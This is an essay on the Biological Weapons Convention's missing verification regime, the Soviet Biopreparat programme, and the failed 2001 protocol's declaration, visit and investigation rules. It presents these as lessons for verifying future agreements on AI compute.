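# The Biological Weapons Convention's Missing Verification System and the Case for Verifying AI Compute

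## What does the Biological Weapons Convention ban, and why has it no inspectors?

The Biological Weapons Convention is an international treaty that forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, which are germs and toxins intended for hostile use and the devices that deliver them. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972, took effect on 26 March 1975 and had 189 member states by May 2025. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw the production of an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. It has no inspectors, and no organisation has a standing right to enter a laboratory in a member state to check compliance. The Soviet Union, a founding member, ran an enormous secret weapons programme throughout its membership. People who want international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) study this record to learn how much of the convention's trouble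 came from the missing checks. Like the convention, an AI agreement might have to restrict work that looks much the same from outside whether its purpose is harmless or not.

Verification means gathering and judging information to decide whether a party is keeping to an agreement. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, say it includes both giving members continuing assurance that the others comply and investigating promptly and impartially when one seems not to. They also distinguish investigating an alleged attack, which is fieldwork much like tracing a disease outbreak, from searching for forbidden development or production, which requires access to laboratories, factories and stores. The UN Secretary-General has a mechanism for investigating alleged attacks,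 but nothing comparable exists for laboratories and factories. Those sites are difficult to check because of dual use, meaning that the same equipment and skills serve both permitted and prohibited purposes.

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Developers arrive at those numbers through a training run, a computation that processes data and adjusts the weights as it goes. An algorithm is the procedure a computation follows, which here means the method for adjusting the weights. Compute means both the processing power this takes and the chips that supply it. People can copy weights and algorithms because they are information, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, house and power.

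### A ban on purposes

Under Article I, members promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" weapons, equipment or means of delivery designed to use germs or toxins for hostile purposes. It also bans the germs and toxins themselves, but only those "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes, according to the treaty text published by the U.S. Department of State.

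Whether the Biological Weapons Convention allows someone to hold a microbe or toxin depends on the purpose, a rule lawyers call a general-purpose criterion. A vaccine maker may lawfully keep the bacterium that causes anthrax, but an army that keeps the same strain to fill bombs breaks the treaty. Quantity also matters, since a few vials fit a research project and a warehouse full fits no peaceful purpose, but the text sets no threshold. The drafters had good reason to avoid a list of banned agents. Several toxins that armies once developed are now research tools, and botulinum toxin is a medicine, as Tucker pointed out in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*. Sarin and mustard gas have no such uses, so a treaty can simply prohibit them.

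Bijl, Cürük and Ding argue in *The INTENT Framework* that because legality depends on purpose, the ban already covers techniques that nobody had thought of in 1972, such as gene editing and the design of pathogens with AI, and does not need rewriting. But they also note that the same rule requires an accuser to prove intent, which is close to impossible from the outside, and lets governments disagree in good faith about what the ban covers. When Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping the crop-eating insect *Thrips palmi* from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands took the view that the convention did not cover insects.

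Another weakness is that Article I covers development and production but not research. A state may therefore study dangerous pathogens for defence, and the early stages of defensive and offensive projects can look identical. An inspector enforcing Article I would have to establish what a laboratory contained and judge what it was for.

### Consultation and complaint

The convention gives members two procedures in place of inspections. Article V commits them to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem under the treaty, either directly or through the United Nations. Article VI allows a member that finds another in breach to complain to the UN Security Council, and obliges every member to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The complaint "should include all possible evidence confirming its validity", but the convention gives the complainant no means of collecting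 evidence. A government that suspects a breach but has little intelligence capacity therefore has very little evidence to submit.

Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can also veto its decisions. *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (Sims, 2001) describes an attempt to limit this power when the Council handles a complaint. Neutral and non-aligned states, led by Alva Myrdal of Sweden, proposed an amendment asking the Council to treat fact-finding as a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. A permanent member could then have blocked action on the findings but not the investigation itself. The amendment failed, so a permanent member can stop an investigation into its own conduct, or an ally's, before it begins.

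According to Sims, no state had used the complaint procedure as of 2001. Russia became the first in 2022, when it alleged that the United States was backing weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the allegation and, according to Bijl and colleagues, accused Russia of using the convention to spread disinformation. The UN Security Council declined to open the investigation Russia wanted. Members have held only two formal consultative meetings under Article V, one on Cuba's allegation about insects in 1997 and one on Russia's allegation in 2022.

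The treaty relied on each government's word even for the disposal of old stocks. Members had nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use. In January 1976, the heads of the US federal departments certified to their own president that they had complied as of 26 December 1975.

Nuclear and chemical weapons treaties do have inspectors. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear arms accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who keep accounts of uranium and plutonium and look for discrepancies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has its own inspectorate in The Hague, and members can demand a challenge inspection when they doubt another's compliance. Cross (2021) notes that the convention's arrival made the gap in the older biological treaty conspicuous. Material accounting would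 be hard to apply to biology. Revill and colleagues cite Filippa Lentzos, a scholar of biological arms control, who judges that biology "defies material accountancy-type verification methodologies". Microbes multiply, so a correct inventory from last week puts no limit on what a laboratory holds today.

### Why the negotiators settled for so little

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of germ weapons and poison gas but left governments free to make and keep both. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, call the 1972 convention a true disarmament treaty by comparison, because it aimed to eliminate the weapons altogether. For most of the years between the two agreements, diplomats treated chemical and biological weapons as a single problem. Britain separated them on 10 July 1969 by submitting a draft treaty on biological weapons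 alone to the disarmament conference in Geneva. On 25 November President Richard Nixon renounced all methods of biological warfare and confined the American programme to defensive research, and early the next year the White House extended the decision to toxins. The Soviet Union insisted on a treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons until 30 March 1971, when it submitted its own draft on biological weapons.

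The British plan lacked inspection from the start. Eleven days after the minister Fred Mulley presented it, a member of the House of Commons pressed him for some way to act before a complaint instead of after one, according to Hansard (1969), the official record of debates. Mulley replied that the nature of these weapons made it impossible to inspect beforehand in a way that would "guarantee no possible illicit manufacture was taking place". He was probably right about a guarantee, but that is a severe standard. Inspections that only made cheating riskier and more expensive would fail it and still be worth something.

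The United States had reached much the same view for slightly different reasons. In the spring of 1971, Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon* that on-site verification could not work "without also being extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and that biological weapons were in any case of "questionable utility". All the agencies therefore considered a complaint procedure the only attainable system and "adequate for these particular weapons". Since the United States had already given up the weapons on its own, even a weak treaty looked worthwhile, because it would bind other countries to a policy that the United States was going to follow anyway.

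Kissinger also reported in the memorandum that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification; both relied on complaints and on investigation under UN auspices. Moscow therefore did not force inspectors out of an earlier draft, as is commonly said. When the two superpowers negotiated the final language between April and August 1971, they removed the British provision for the UN Secretary-General to investigate certain alleged breaches, the explicit ban on use, and every reference to research. Sims attributes this largely to hurry. In his account, Nixon and Kissinger wanted almost any biological treaty finished quickly to clear the way for the SALT talks on nuclear missiles. When the two governments presented their identical texts on 5 August, no other Western state would co-sponsor the American one. Britain, Canada, Italy and the Netherlands put their names to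 a revised draft in September, and the UN General Assembly commended the convention on 16 December by 110 votes to none. France abstained, in part because its representative thought the international controls inadequate.

The Soviet government also shares the blame for the missing inspectors. According to *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (2019), the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification before the Stockholm Conference of 1986, a European security negotiation. Cross writes that American officials knew this and saw little point in asking, and quotes the chief US negotiator, James Leonard, calling the result a "gentleman's agreement". Each side also suspected the other of continuing biological weapons work in secret, according to Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025). Such suspicion gave each side a reason to want inspectors in the other country and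 to keep them out of its own, and during the Cold War the wish to keep them out prevailed.

Of the several explanations available at the time, the most important seems to have been that Western governments put little value on germ weapons, which made a ban on trust acceptable to them. Chemical weapons offer a rough test. The adversary was the same, Soviet objections to inspectors applied to chemical plants as much as to biological ones, and Mulley's remark that a guarantee was impossible covered both. Yet nobody concluded an uninspected chemical treaty in 1972. Many states kept chemical arsenals as a deterrent, and the United States argued that they would be reluctant to give them up without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. Negotiations over that assurance ran for another two decades. If Western governments had thought germ weapons mattered, the same doubts about checking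 would have been grounds for delaying a biological treaty too.

### The Soviet programme

Soviet leaders reached a different conclusion about the value of biological weapons. Their commanders had also been losing interest as Soviet nuclear forces grew. Then Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Kremlin, wrote an influential paper on what the new biotechnology could do for weapons. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the modern programme to a classified decree of 1971, the same year Soviet diplomats accepted the idea of a separate biological treaty. A secret council under the Academy of Sciences began to supervise the work in 1972, when the Soviet Union signed the convention. In 1973 the leadership created Biopreparat, an industrial association that gave the programme a civilian cover.

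The programme was large but well hidden. Smithson, who has visited 16 of the sites and interviewed more than a hundred of the scientists, counts 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Many Biopreparat plants also made veterinary and pharmaceutical products, some for export, so their directors could give a partly true answer to anyone who asked what the plants did. Scientists lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and managers revealed the programme's purpose to them in stages. Recruits often believed they had taken ordinary research posts. Those admitted to the second level of secrecy learned that the work was connected to weapons, but were told it was purely defensive, a response to an American threat. Only at the third level did they learn that it was offensive. Few people knew everything their own institute did.

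Outsiders got one clear sign of Soviet military work with anthrax in April 1979, when spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat sold by illegal traders. The United States thought this implausible because testimony reaching the West described inhaled anthrax, while contaminated meat causes the intestinal form. Article V was meant for problems like this, and by 1981 the United States had raised the outbreak with the Soviet Union under it three times. The Soviet government repeated its explanation about the meat and maintained that providing one had met its obligation.

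Sims calls these exchanges a dialogue of the deaf and faults the United States for not taking the next step, a consultative meeting of experts open to all members, which the convention's first review conference had identified as an option in March 1980. Such a meeting would have put the Soviet account before specialists from many countries and might have embarrassed Soviet officials. It probably would not have settled anything, because no provision of the treaty obliged the Soviet Union to open the plant or the hospital files. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak, and an American team under the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson was able to work in the city. The team traced where the victims had been at the time of the release and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind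 of the plant.

By then insiders had exposed the programme itself. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, seventeen years after the convention opened for signature. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director and one of the few people who could see the whole programme, left for the United States in 1992. Their evidence changed what Western governments believed and identified specific sites.

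### Visits without a treaty behind them

American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts said the work was defensive, but the visitors were not convinced. Russia, Britain and the United States formalized these visits in a joint statement in September 1992. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive work, and the three governments agreed to open their civilian sites to one another, and later their military sites. Western teams visited Russian facilities in 1993 and 1994. In return, Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain, including premises of the drug company Pfizer.

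The visits then lapsed because the three sides never agreed on terms for entering the military laboratories. This left the Russian defence ministry's own biological sites, including the one in Yekaterinburg, closed to foreigners, although they were the most important places to visit. The visits depended on political goodwill and strict reciprocity, with no inspectorate and no rule for what should happen when a host refused, so a refusal was enough to end them.

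The evidence suggests that inspectors could have found signs of the Soviet programme without a defector, but not that they would have caught it in the 1970s. Sverdlovsk was the strongest case for inspection. A team with a right to examine patients' records and interview families in 1979 would very likely have reached the same finding as Meselson's group, which started thirteen years later. Inspectors can also judge production capacity on site. The CIA and the Pentagon thought that Alibek exaggerated how much the programme could make, but Smithson writes that the question looked different once Americans had gone inside plants such as Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, under a US programme for dismantling Soviet weapons, and seen their astonishing capacity.

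Inspectors would have found it harder to establish a facility's purpose. Biological facilities have few distinguishing marks on the outside, which limits what satellites can contribute, and Smithson thinks peaceful and military work are hardly easier to tell apart indoors. A scientist at the second level of secrecy would have told an inspector that the institute worked on defence, and would have believed it. Insiders revealed what inspectors could not have found by walking through a laboratory, including the decree of 1971, the chain of command linking dozens of institutes, and the billion-dollar five-year plan that Mikhail Gorbachev approved in 1987. Inspectors would also have needed to know where to go, because a government willing to run such a programme would presumably have left the worst sites off any list it handed over. The teams of the 1990s knew which sites to visit in good part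 because Pasechnik had told them. Still, inspection and inside testimony supported each other. Defectors gave other governments reasons for suspicion and the locations of sites, and physical access gave those governments evidence they could check for themselves.

### The voluntary reports

While the programme was still secret, the convention's members tried a milder remedy. At their second review conference, in September 1986, they agreed to exchange data every year, and a meeting of scientific experts worked out the procedures the following spring. In these reports, which diplomats call confidence-building measures, states describe such things as their high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The third review conference enlarged the scheme in 1991, and states were then also to declare vaccine plants, defence research and any past offensive programmes.

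The reports are weak as verification because no one checks them. The Soviet Union submitted them from the beginning, while Biopreparat was in full operation. Reporting is a political commitment that isn't legally binding, and in most years fewer than half of the members have sent in a report. Other members can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing report, since the government may have something to hide or may have no official with the time to fill in the forms.

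In 1991, members considered creating a two-person UN unit to support the enlarged scheme but, by Sims's account, let the idea lapse for lack of money. The convention had no permanent staff until 2007, and in 2022 it had three. However, the 1991 conference appointed a group of government experts to examine whether verification was technically possible, and their report led to the negotiations on a binding protocol that began in 1995.

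## How would the 2001 protocol have worked?

The government experts appointed in 1991, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible ways to check compliance. Some could be used from a distance, such as following a country's scientific publications, comparing export records or photographing sites from satellites. Others required entering a site to interview staff, audit records, take samples or leave monitoring instruments running. The experts considered what each method would reveal and miss, whether it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, what it would cost, and how far it would expose commercial secrets.

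VEREX reported in September 1993. According to Revill and colleagues, it judged combinations of measures favourably but warned that some of the techniques still had technical shortcomings. Combining measures makes sense because visitors can use a declaration to decide where to look, then check whether it is accurate.

A special conference of the convention's members considered the report in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group, open to every member, to draft a legally binding instrument. The group's mandate, reproduced in part in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (Dando and Whitby, 2024), referred only to "possible verification measures". These measures were to cover all relevant facilities and be reliable, but also be as non-intrusive as possible and not lead to abuse. The group also had to consider definitions, better voluntary reports and the convention's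 Article X, which promises cooperation in peaceful biology. Developing countries demanded action on Article X, and the other delegations accepted it as a necessary incentive for those countries to join.

About 55 states took part in the Ad Hoc Group, which met for 24 sessions in Geneva between 1995 and 2001. From the summer of 1997 the delegates worked on a "rolling text", a draft in which disputed wording stood in square brackets, often next to alternatives. More than a thousand pairs of brackets remained in early 2001. Delegates disagreed, for example, about how far back states should report their past weapons programmes. *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* (Rissanen, 2001) lists 1925, 1946 and 1975 as proposed starting dates. China favoured 1925 because it would cover Japan's wartime programme.

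The group's chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had been consulting delegations privately since July 2000. On 30 March 2001 he issued the composite text, a 210-page draft with a compromise on every open question, including 1946 as the date for past programmes. He told delegates he had meant to make all of them unhappy. About forty countries welcomed the draft that spring as a basis for finishing the talks, while China, Iran, Pakistan and a few others wanted to go back to negotiating the disputed passages in brackets. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) reports that when the last session opened in July, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the states taking part supported the draft. On 25 July the United States said it could not accept the text even with changes, because it would not strengthen confidence in compliance, and the negotiations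 collapsed.

### The planned organisation

The protocol would have set up an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons, probably in The Hague or Geneva. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text*, published in May 2001, puts its staff at about 250. A director-general would have run the secretariat, which would have collected declarations and sent out teams. All member states would have met about once a year to set policy and deal with violations.

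Contested cases would have gone to an Executive Council of 51 states elected for two-year terms. Western states would have had 12 seats, Africa 11, Latin America and the Caribbean 9, Eastern Europe 7, East Asia and the Pacific 7, and West and South Asia 5. The council would have decided on investigations by majority vote, so no single country could have blocked one the way a permanent member of the UN Security Council can under the convention's own complaint procedure. No single country could have kept the protocol from taking effect either, because it needed 65 ratifications, with a minimum number from each region, but did not require any particular state to ratify.

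### What states had to declare

Within 180 days of joining, each state would have reported any offensive biological weapons programme it had run between 1946 and the date the convention took effect for it. It would also have reported its defensive work over the previous ten years. After that, it would have filed a declaration by 30 April each year.

The negotiators had argued for years over which sites states should declare each year. Listing every laboratory that could grow a dangerous microbe would have given the secretariat too much paperwork, so the composite text used triggers, which are features of a site or its work that oblige a state to declare it. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) describes these triggers. The text required states to declare every laboratory at the maximum level of containment (the sealed rooms and filtered air that keep microbes from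 escaping). They had to declare a laboratory one level down only if its working area exceeded 100 square metres and it had made vaccines, carried out certain other production, or genetically modified an organism or toxin on the protocol's list. Elsewhere, they had to declare work with listed agents when it was combined with certain kinds of production, genetic engineering or aerosol experiments. Vaccine production was also a trigger by itself in specified circumstances. The list of agents was used only to decide which sites to declare, and the convention's ban still covered organisms that were not on it.

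The protocol would have required every state to summarise its whole biodefence programme, but to declare individual sites only above a certain size. The main threshold for work on subjects such as virulence and the behaviour of airborne germs was 15 staff or 15 person-years of effort. If no site met that threshold, the state would have had to declare those with more than two people doing experimental work. Defence sites would also have had to report how much listed material they held, but only in ranges such as "up to 10 grams" or "10–50 grams".

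The declaration requirements would have produced a fairly short list of sites. Several European governments expected to declare tens of sites each, Pearson and colleagues report, whereas Britain had declared more than 550 plants at over 150 sites under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The protocol also included penalties that the voluntary reports lacked. A government whose yearly report was six months late would have lost access to other states' declarations, and could later have lost its vote or its right to sit on the council.

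A company might, for example, make anthrax vaccine for cattle in a plant with several large fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. Its government would have declared the plant every April, because the plant produced a vaccine and handled a listed bacterium. Other governments could then have read that the plant existed, what kind of work it did and what relevant equipment it had. They would not have learned the company's recipes, because the forms asked for no confidential information.

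### Random visits

The secretariat could have made at most 120 visits a year worldwide. Between 60 and 90 of these would have been "randomly selected transparency visits", routine checks that implied no suspicion. Another 6 to 30 would have been for states that had asked for help, for instance with filling in their declarations. States that declared more sites would have been more likely to receive random visits, but every state with declared sites would have received at least two in five years. No state would have received more than seven random visits a year, and no single site more than three in five years.

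If the vaccine plant's country has 40 sites open to random visits, the plant has less than a one-in-five chance of being visited in a given year, even if the country receives the maximum of seven visits. Its manager could reasonably expect a visit at some point but would not worry much about it.

Suppose the plant is drawn for a visit. The government gets 14 days' notice before a team of up to four people arrives. The team may normally bring instant cameras, voice recorders, protective clothing and computers, but its hosts operate the cameras and decide whether it may use the rest. The government also decides which rooms the team enters and which documents it reads. If the government wants technical advice, the team can stay for up to two extra days.

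If the host cooperated, four experienced visitors could learn a good deal. In *Allergic Reaction*, a defence of the draft, the American campaigner on biological weapons Rosenberg explains that visitors would judge what a plant was capable of and whether that made sense for its stated purpose, without trying to reconstruct exactly what it had been doing. At the vaccine plant, they could compare the number and size of the fermenters with the amount of vaccine the company sells. If they found equipment for drying bacteria into a fine powder, they could ask why a maker of cattle vaccine needs it. But they could not take a sample from a fermenter, so they would leave without knowing for certain which strain was growing in it. If the host refused them access to part of the plant, their report could not comment on the refusal. Rissanen writes that this rule frustrated some delegations. It is hard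 to defend, since a refusal is among the more useful things a visitor could report.

The stated aim of the visits was correspondingly modest. In the composite text, the aim changed from confirming that declarations were accurate to increasing confidence that they were consistent with what went on at the site. Rosenberg attributes this change to the United States.

### Questions about a declaration

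Another government might read the declaration and find that the plant's fermenters could produce ten times as much vaccine as the company has ever sold. Under the protocol, that government or the director-general could ask for an explanation without accusing anyone of making weapons. The plant's government would have 30 days to answer in writing. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the two sides would meet. The director-general could then suggest that the government invite a team to the plant. If no invitation came within 21 days, the question would go to the Executive Council, which could order a "clarification visit".

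According to Rissanen, the council needed a two-thirds majority to order a visit if it could not reach consensus. Brugger says such a visit required seven days' notice, but Rosenberg, in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, says every kind of visit required at least two weeks. Even with seven days' notice, a government that used all its time could delay an unwanted team for about two months, not counting the meeting and the council's deliberations. The host would then have the same control over access as in a random visit.

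Western delegations wanted this procedure to cover sites that a government had failed to declare, while China and Iran wanted such cases handled through consultation. Tóth let the government being questioned choose between the two. The director-general could also ask that government to declare the undeclared site.

### Investigations

An accusation that the plant was making weapons would have led to an investigation, under stricter rules. The accusing state would have had to submit details such as the place and approximate time of the suspected activity. If the director-general found the request complete, it would have gone to the Executive Council. Investigators would have examined either a particular site (a "facility investigation") or an area where somebody had allegedly used biological weapons or a disease outbreak looked suspicious (a "field investigation").

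Many Western delegations wanted investigations to start automatically unless the council voted to stop them, which diplomats called a red-light procedure. Many non-aligned states feared frivolous or malicious accusations and preferred a green-light procedure, in which an investigation would start only if a majority approved it. Tóth used both procedures, as the table shows. The fractions in the table refer to council members present and voting.

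| Request | When the investigation goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's territory | Unless three-quarters vote to stop it |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Unless a simple majority votes to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's territory | Unless two-thirds vote to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Only if a simple majority votes for it |
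| Suspected violation at a particular facility | Only if a simple majority votes for it |

A country that believed it had been attacked could therefore get inspectors onto its own soil almost at will, but getting them into another country's laboratory was much harder. The Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979 would have fallen under the fourth rule, so the United States would have needed a majority. Rosenberg thinks that a challenge would have been politically feasible, and that the Soviet Union would have had to defy the treaty openly by barring the team. That may be right, but if all 51 members voted, a majority would have been 26, and the Western group would have held only 12 seats. The other 14 votes might have been hard to find during the Cold War.

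If the council approved an investigation of the vaccine plant, the government would get at least 12 hours' notice before a team of up to 25 people arrived. It would have to let them into the plant within 108 hours of being notified, and they could then work there for up to 84 hours. A field investigation could involve up to 30 people and last up to 30 days. It could cover up to 1,000 square kilometres for a human outbreak, or 7,500 for one among animals or plants, and the team could widen the area only if the host agreed.

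Inside the plant, the team would have worked under managed access, rules that let the inspected side protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The inspectors had to start with the least intrusive methods and go further only as their task required. The company could cover sensitive equipment or limit the inspectors' time in a room, and the government could close off particularly sensitive areas that had nothing to do with the accusation. Wherever the government gave less than full access, it was expected to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it was complying. It might, for example, cover the control panel of a patented process but let the inspectors measure the tank, or keep them out of a room but show them the records of what was made there. States could not use their right to confidentiality to conceal a violation.

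The investigators would see far more of the plant than the four visitors did. They would have more people, more time, a specific allegation to test, and the right to ask for samples. But the government would have the final say on access and could refuse the samples. A company that was really making only cattle vaccine would have good reason to cooperate and could probably clear its name. If the government had something to hide, it could withhold the decisive evidence, and the team could then report only what it had been refused, without reaching a finding.

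The council would then consider the team's report. If a state did not resolve the doubts about its compliance, the members could suspend its rights under the protocol. If it had seriously damaged the convention, they could also recommend joint penalties. They could take the case to the UN General Assembly or to the Security Council, where the veto would apply again. An accuser that had abused the procedure could lose its seat on the council or its right to request investigations.

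### Technology and exports

The convention both restricts and encourages trade in dual-use equipment such as fermenters. Article III forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons, while Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many industrial countries coordinate their export restrictions through an informal body called the Australia Group. China, Iran and several other states thought the group was discriminatory and held back their development. They wanted the protocol to replace it with common rules and a procedure for disputing refused sales.

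The composite text would have required each state to review its export controls and report on them within 180 days, and then to declare every year its total exports of certain equipment, such as specialised fermenters. States could have consulted one another about a sale, but no international body could have overturned a refusal. Tóth told delegates that the choice was between a partial agreement and none. The European Union disliked even the clause on consultation, while China insisted that export controls outside the protocol should end.

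The draft offered developing countries more on cooperation. It committed members to help one another detect and control disease and to share technology for peaceful uses of genetic engineering. Members would have reported every year on what they had done. A committee of 57 states would have monitored the results, and a department of the secretariat would have worked only on cooperation.

### What supporters thought it could do

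The composite text was meant to raise or dispel suspicions, so that governments could direct their own intelligence services to the right places. Rosenberg wrote that it was "not designed to find the smoking gun", and almost none of its defenders claimed that it would reliably catch a cheat. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a September 2001 editorial in a specialist bulletin on chemical and biological weapons, described the aim as deterrence, by making a government that was considering a secret programme less sure that it could hide it.

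Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, made the most careful version of this argument, and Rosenberg relied on it heavily. A government that wants biological weapons would ideally make them inside a legitimate commercial plant, which gives it an innocent reason to buy equipment and hire staff. If it has to declare the plant and might receive visitors there, the visitors could notice the weapons work. The government can move the work to a secret site, but then it loses its cover story. Equipment and activities that would have looked ordinary in a declared vaccine plant become evidence of a violation because nobody declared them. A satellite image or a defector's tip about the site could then lead to a request for an investigation.

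Biopreparat, the civilian front of the Soviet weapons programme, shows that governments do use this kind of cover. The argument depends on visitors being able to reach the plants that would make the best cover, not on their being able to prove anything. The composite text fell well short of this. It exempted many plants that made drugs and antibiotics from random visits at least until the protocol's first review conference, up to five years after it took effect, as Brugger notes in *Tóth Issues Draft BWC Protocol, Reactions in Geneva Mixed*. During those years, a government could have hidden a weapons programme in an exempt antibiotics factory without fearing a random visit. An investigation could still have reached the factory, but only after another state had become suspicious and won a vote.

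The supporters also had some practical evidence. Governments reported 12 trial visits to the Ad Hoc Group, half of them involving more than one country or foreign observers. In every report, they concluded that such visits would strengthen the convention and that hosts could protect confidential information. This is good evidence on confidentiality, which worried companies most, but weaker evidence on deterrence, because the hosts presumably had nothing to hide.

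## Why is biological work so hard to inspect?

Inspectors have to work out what a biological plant is for from its tanks, freezers, records and staff. The composite text would have given them little time and few rights. More generous rules would have helped, but much of the difficulty comes from biology itself.

Companies use fermenters to make medicines, yogurt and beer, and a government that wants weapons can buy the same machines on the open market (Smithson, *Prepared Statement Before the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs*, 2002). UN inspectors who monitored Iraq in the 1990s therefore had to watch breweries as well as laboratories. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) lists 79 monitored sites, including 35 universities and research centres and 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. The inspectors knew of only five that had played a significant part in Iraq's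 weapons programme.

Smithson thinks an inspector could still notice signs that do not fit the declared product, such as the wrong level of safety precautions or an odd arrangement of equipment. But inspectors have to know what is normal, which varies between countries. Yang (2014), in *Biological Inspections in Iraq*, recalls serving on a UN team in 1998 that came across a senior Iraqi scientist handling bacteria at an open bench without gloves or a mask. The inspectors hurried out to put on protective gear, and another Iraqi scientist told them the staff never used any for that procedure. Yang concluded that people can do weapons work in conditions a foreign scientist would refuse, so inspectors cannot rule out a site because its safety equipment is poor.

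Biological weapons work can also be done at small sites. Iraq later said that in 1988 eight people working in a run-down former animal-feed plant made botulinum toxin for its weapons programme. Work on that scale needs very little space, equipment, energy or supplies that outsiders might notice, whereas the largest AI training runs need whole data centres. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Zakaria and Naik (2025) warn that inspectors who concentrated on maximum-containment laboratories could miss a threat from a less secure laboratory or a network of small ones.

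Chemical inspectors can compare what goes into a plant with what comes out. In Smithson's example, five tons of ingredients make about five tons of poison gas. But a biological producer can start from a drop of seed culture, and some 500 registered collections in 59 countries hold cultures for legitimate research. In 1995, British negotiators told the Ad Hoc Group that simple "bean counting" of microbes and equipment would not strengthen the convention (Pearson, 1997, *The Necessity for Non-Challenge Visits*). They wanted inspectors to judge whether the information about a site was consistent and plausible.

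Russia proposed treating a site as lawful if its stocks of germs and toxins stayed below fixed quantities. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, objects that such thresholds would have created safe harbours for offensive work. The objection seems right, because a government could keep a stock below the limit and grow more when it wanted to. Growth media, the nutrients that microbes feed on, are easier to track because producers use them up and have to buy more, and sellers keep records.

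A guilty government can also remove much of the evidence before inspectors see it. *House of Cards* (2001), a study of inspection methods by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reports that technical advances allow a government to clean a facility's pipes in minutes. Yang writes that a plant can switch from forbidden work to making ordinary drugs within 48 hours. The composite text would have given a host days to prepare, even for an investigation. It takes longer to falsify years of purchase records, or to coach dozens of employees to give the same false account.

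Defensive research can at first look just like offensive work, so a government with an offensive programme can claim that its research is defensive. Until July 1995 Iraq admitted only to a small defensive research programme with ten staff. An inspector could not have disproved this from the experiments alone. Filling bombs with biological agents is much harder to explain as defence, which may be why Iraq kept denying that it had done so even after it admitted making the agents. Governments with no offensive programme may also want to keep their defensive work secret. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, wrote of American activities in 2001 whose compliance with the convention was questionable, and noted foreign concern that the United States would not open them to scrutiny.

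Much of the capability to make biological weapons is knowledge, which inspectors cannot seize. In the summer of 1991, Iraqi officials ordered weapons sites to pack up their most important documents, mainly on production technology, and hand them to the security services. They then told the UN that they had destroyed all the paperwork. Even if they had, the scientists would have remembered much of it. But inspectors can learn something about what people know by talking to them. Yang writes that an inspector at the Al Kindi veterinary vaccine plant could tell from watching the process and discussing it with the staff that they did not know how to make advanced vaccines.

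### What samples can show

An inspector can swab a surface or draw liquid from a tank, and a laboratory can then identify the microbe or toxin in the sample. The result is most useful when it contradicts the site's declaration, as it would if anthrax were found in a tank at a plant declared to make only animal feed.

But a positive result may well be innocent. A company that makes anthrax vaccine keeps anthrax on site, and a veterinary laboratory may have received it from a sick animal, since the disease occurs naturally in cattle, sheep and goats. Identifying the exact strain helps if the site has a reliable list of what it holds, but Yang's team found Iraqi freezers in which some vials had no documents or carried the wrong catalogue number. Some inspectors took these errors as signs of deceit. Colleagues who had worked in laboratories knew that a few mistakes among hundreds of vials are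 normal, and they could usually resolve the discrepancies by talking to the staff. If doubts remained, they could culture the vial's contents to identify them.

A negative result is also ambiguous, because the staff may have cleaned the equipment or the inspector may have sampled the wrong place.

The UN's chemical inspectors in Iraq had automatic air samplers at several plants and a laboratory in Baghdad that could detect a few parts per billion. The biological inspectors had to send samples to laboratories in cooperating countries, which was slow and expensive, so they saved sampling for particular questions, such as what was dripping from a tank at one of Saddam Hussein's presidential sites. The UN bought equipment for a biological laboratory, but Iraq stopped cooperating before it was ready. Inspectors today would have better tools, including the portable DNA sequencers that Zakaria and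 Naik recommend. Sequencers would help them identify a microbe sooner, but not determine why somebody was growing it.

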